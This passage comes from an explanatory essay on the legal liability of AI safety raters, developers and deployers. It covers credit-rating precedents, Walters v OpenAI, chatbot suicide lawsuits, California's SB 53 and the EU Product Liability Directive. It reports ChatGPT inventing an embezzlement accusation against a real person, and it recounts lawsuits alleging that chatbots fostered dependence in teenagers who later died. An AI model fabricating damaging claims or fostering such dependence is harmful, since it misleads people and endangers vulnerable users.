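The court limited who could sue. A rater owes a duty to the group it means to influence, such as the small class of investors allowed to buy these notes, but not to everyone who might hear about the rating. De Bruyne finds a similar distinction in constitutional law, where ratings published for everyone get stronger protection than ratings prepared for a few clients. An AI rater would therefore face more legal risk from a private assessment for a school district than from the same words published on its website.

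An Australian case shows how a rater's definitions can be used against it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given its top rating, AAA, to a complex product that local councils bought. In 2012 a court ruled that the rating conveyed both that the product's ability to pay was "extremely strong" and that S&P had reached this view on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. Neither claim was true, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Court of Australia Issues Landmark Judgment Against S&P and ABN Amro*. S&P had taken a key volatility figure of 15% from the bank that created the product, when the correct figure was about 28%. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

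A vaguer definition of AAA might have defeated the claim about strength, but not the claim about care. The Australian court also found that S&P's disclaimers contradicted the purpose of a rating, which investors use because they believe it. The same objection might apply in Australia to MLCommons' statement that readers use AILuminate grades at their own risk.

Calling a rating unreliable also damages the rater's business. When the US Justice Department sued S&P for fraud, the company argued that no reasonable investor would have relied on its claims of independence and objectivity. Judge David Carter asked whether S&P meant that its ratings had added "absolutely zero material value" (Carrier Management, 2013). S&P settled the federal and state cases in 2015 for $1.375 billion, without any finding that it had broken the law (Fortune, 2015).

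A rater can also be sued over a physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher because the seal implied that someone had taken care to examine the shoes. This is the closest parallel to a case in which a teenager comes to harm while using a well-rated chatbot.

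Liability can make raters harsher. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, Congress exposed credit-rating agencies to liability as experts when a company included their ratings in the documents for certain securities. The agencies refused to let companies include the ratings, and the market for new asset-backed securities froze. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the law passed, agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings. The agencies feared lawsuits from investors who had trusted a rating that was too high.

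AI raters have more to fear from developers than from injured users. A developer knows at once that it has received a harsh label, can point to lost sales and can afford lawyers. An injured user has to show that a lenient label influenced somebody's decision. This imbalance probably leads small raters to choose soft or vague words, though direct evidence is scarce.

### Warnings that help the developer

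ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win the first major American defamation case over an AI system's invented claims. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it produced a fictitious summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

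Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* adds that the output contained contradictions and other red flags. The warnings also supported the finding on fault because they showed that OpenAI had tried to keep users from being misled.

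Even after this ruling, a standard disclaimer won't necessarily defeat a claim. Riehl had access to the real complaint and soon established that the summary was false. Someone who received the same text in an email, without the warnings, would have less reason to doubt it. The three grounds were also independent, so OpenAI would have won even if the judge had given the warnings no weight.

Still, the case gives developers a reason to display a general warning whether or not it helps users, because a warning that most users have stopped noticing may protect the developer legally.

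In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the company knew or should have known about a danger, that ordinary users wouldn't recognize it, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. Several current chatbot suits include such claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging among other things that it had failed to warn about psychological dependence. In response, OpenAI cited its terms of use, in which it required parental consent for minors and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information.

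In another case, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer sued Character.AI after his suicide. The app had displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one for failure to warn, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The notice warned of false information but did not warn parents that a child could become dependent on an invented companion.

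Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers practices they may want to ban.

Developers could cite the flattery experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues to argue that a warning would have changed little, so its absence may not have caused the harm. Some states make this argument harder by presuming that people would have heeded an adequate warning. The argument could also hurt developers, because a danger that warnings can't reduce is a reason to change the product.

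### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), regulates what developers say about much larger harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, and about whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for one teenager would fall under ordinary consumer law instead.

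Before passing the ban, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these penalties.

The first prominent accusation under the act concerned what a "High" risk category required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The group argued that this category required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant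 those safeguards for models that had both strong hacking skills and the ability to work independently for long periods.

If that explanation was reasonable and in good faith, the exemption might protect OpenAI. A company with a clearly worded framework would have had no such defense. The rule could therefore reward vague promises that are almost impossible to break, such as "We will take appropriate measures," over specific ones that are easy to break, such as "We will add these five safeguards before release."

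A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected more broadly that companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk because any statement might prove misleading. The act limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and report the results of their risk assessments, but they can still word those documents cautiously. The exemption should make precise test results fairly safe to publish, so developers have the most reason to be vague when they make promises.

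### What a rating proves about a school, bank or hospital

A deployer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and its knowledge of a danger affects what care is reasonable. A published "High Risk" label can help prove that knowledge. American rules of evidence generally bar using a secondhand statement to prove that what it says is true, but not to show that someone had been warned. A lawyer might therefore show a jury the label without calling the rater to defend its tests. The lawyer would still need evidence that the deployer had seen the label or should have looked for it, and separate proof that the product was dangerous.

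The label can also change a careful deployer's estimate of risk. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose supervising a chatbot costs a school $20 per pupil a year and a serious injury would cost $1 million. If "Moderate" reasonably leads the school to expect one injury per 100,000 pupils a year, the expected harm is $10 per pupil and supervision isn't worth its cost. If "unsafe for minors" leads it to expect one per 10,000, the expected harm is $100 and supervision is clearly justified. Courts rarely calculate this exactly, and they would also ask whether a careful school would have read the findings under the label.

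Relying on a good rating is evidence of care, but not proof. The Australian judge found it reasonable for the councils to rely on the AAA rating because they couldn't check the product themselves. But she also held the financial company that sold it to them partly liable, even though it had seen the same rating. Similarly, a hospital with its own technical staff would have a weaker excuse for relying on a rating than a small school would. A rating also covers only what the rater tested, so a favorable grade for ordinary homework help would be weak evidence that the same chatbot is suitable for counseling.

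Some laws give more weight to recognized safety procedures. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation and substantially follows a recognized risk-management framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first enacted, presumed that deployers had used reasonable care if they followed its procedures. Both defenses depend on a company's procedures, so a "Good" from a private rater wouldn't be enough. They apply to cases brought by the state and wouldn't block an injured family's ordinary lawsuit.

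A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, went further by proposing that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and that certification give developers a defense in injury lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year. Such a defense would make a certificate much more valuable to developers, which would encourage careful testing but also give them more reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

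### How European law counts a product's presentation

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

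Judges must consider how the company presented the product, including its labeling and instructions. The 1985 directive also counted presentation, but the new one names labeling explicitly. It also requires judges to consider the needs of the group a product is meant for. A chatbot that a developer advertises as "for teens" would therefore have to meet the expectations of parents and teenagers, even if it uses the same technology as the adult version.

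Reassuring words can raise the standard a developer has to meet, but warnings don't lower it in the same way. Under the directive's preamble, a company can't make a defective product safe merely by listing its possible side effects. An "AI can make mistakes" line should therefore help a developer less than it did in Georgia. A third party's rating isn't clearly part of the presentation unless the developer displays it, so developers have a reason to be careful about advertising a good grade.

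The directive mainly covers manufacturers and other suppliers of the product. A school that only uses a chatbot would usually fall under national negligence law instead. If the school sold the chatbot under its own name or changed it substantially, it could count as a manufacturer.

### One injury under three labels

Suppose a private school in the United States gives its pupils a chatbot. A 15-year-old tells it that he plans to hurt himself, and its reply mentions no crisis resource. He is seriously injured, and his family sues. Before the school adopted the chatbot, a rater had found that it named a crisis resource in 74% of the cases where psychiatrists wanted one. The rater published that figure in a report, under a single label. The table shows how the label would change each party's position.

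| Label | Rater | Developer | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe for minors" | Little risk from the family, but the developer may sue for disparagement | Hard to deny knowing about the danger, especially if it marketed the chatbot to schools | Hard to justify unsupervised use |
| "Moderate" | Little risk from the developer, but the family or school may call the label careless | Can argue that an independent rater saw no grave danger | Can argue that it relied on an independent rating |
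| "Level 3" | Depends on the published definition of the level | Gains little from the label in either direction | Has to explain whether it looked up the definition |

If the developer sued over "unsafe for minors", the rater would call the phrase a judgment and cite its tests as support. The developer would reply that "unsafe", like "malicious", implies checkable facts. The rater's best protection would be an accurate record of its tests and their limits.

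The "Moderate" rating would protect the school only if relying on it was reasonable. The family would show the jury the 74% and argue that a school choosing software for a thousand children should have read more than the headline rating. To recover from the rater, the family would have to show that the rater owed it a duty, that the rating was careless and that it affected the school's choice. The school would have a stronger claim against the rater if it had paid for the assessment.

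A label such as "Level 3" means little without its definition. If the rater defined it as "do not give to minors without supervision", a school that had read the definition would be in nearly the same position as one that had seen "unsafe for minors". A parent who saw only the number would have received no real warning, yet the neutral label would still protect the rater well, because the rater could point to the definition.

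In an EU country, the label would matter less to the family's claim against the developer, because the family wouldn't need to prove what the developer knew. The court would mainly have to decide whether a chatbot offered to schools should have named a crisis resource. The label would matter more if the developer had printed "Moderate" in its brochure, since the court would then have to decide how much safety that word had led schools and parents to expect.
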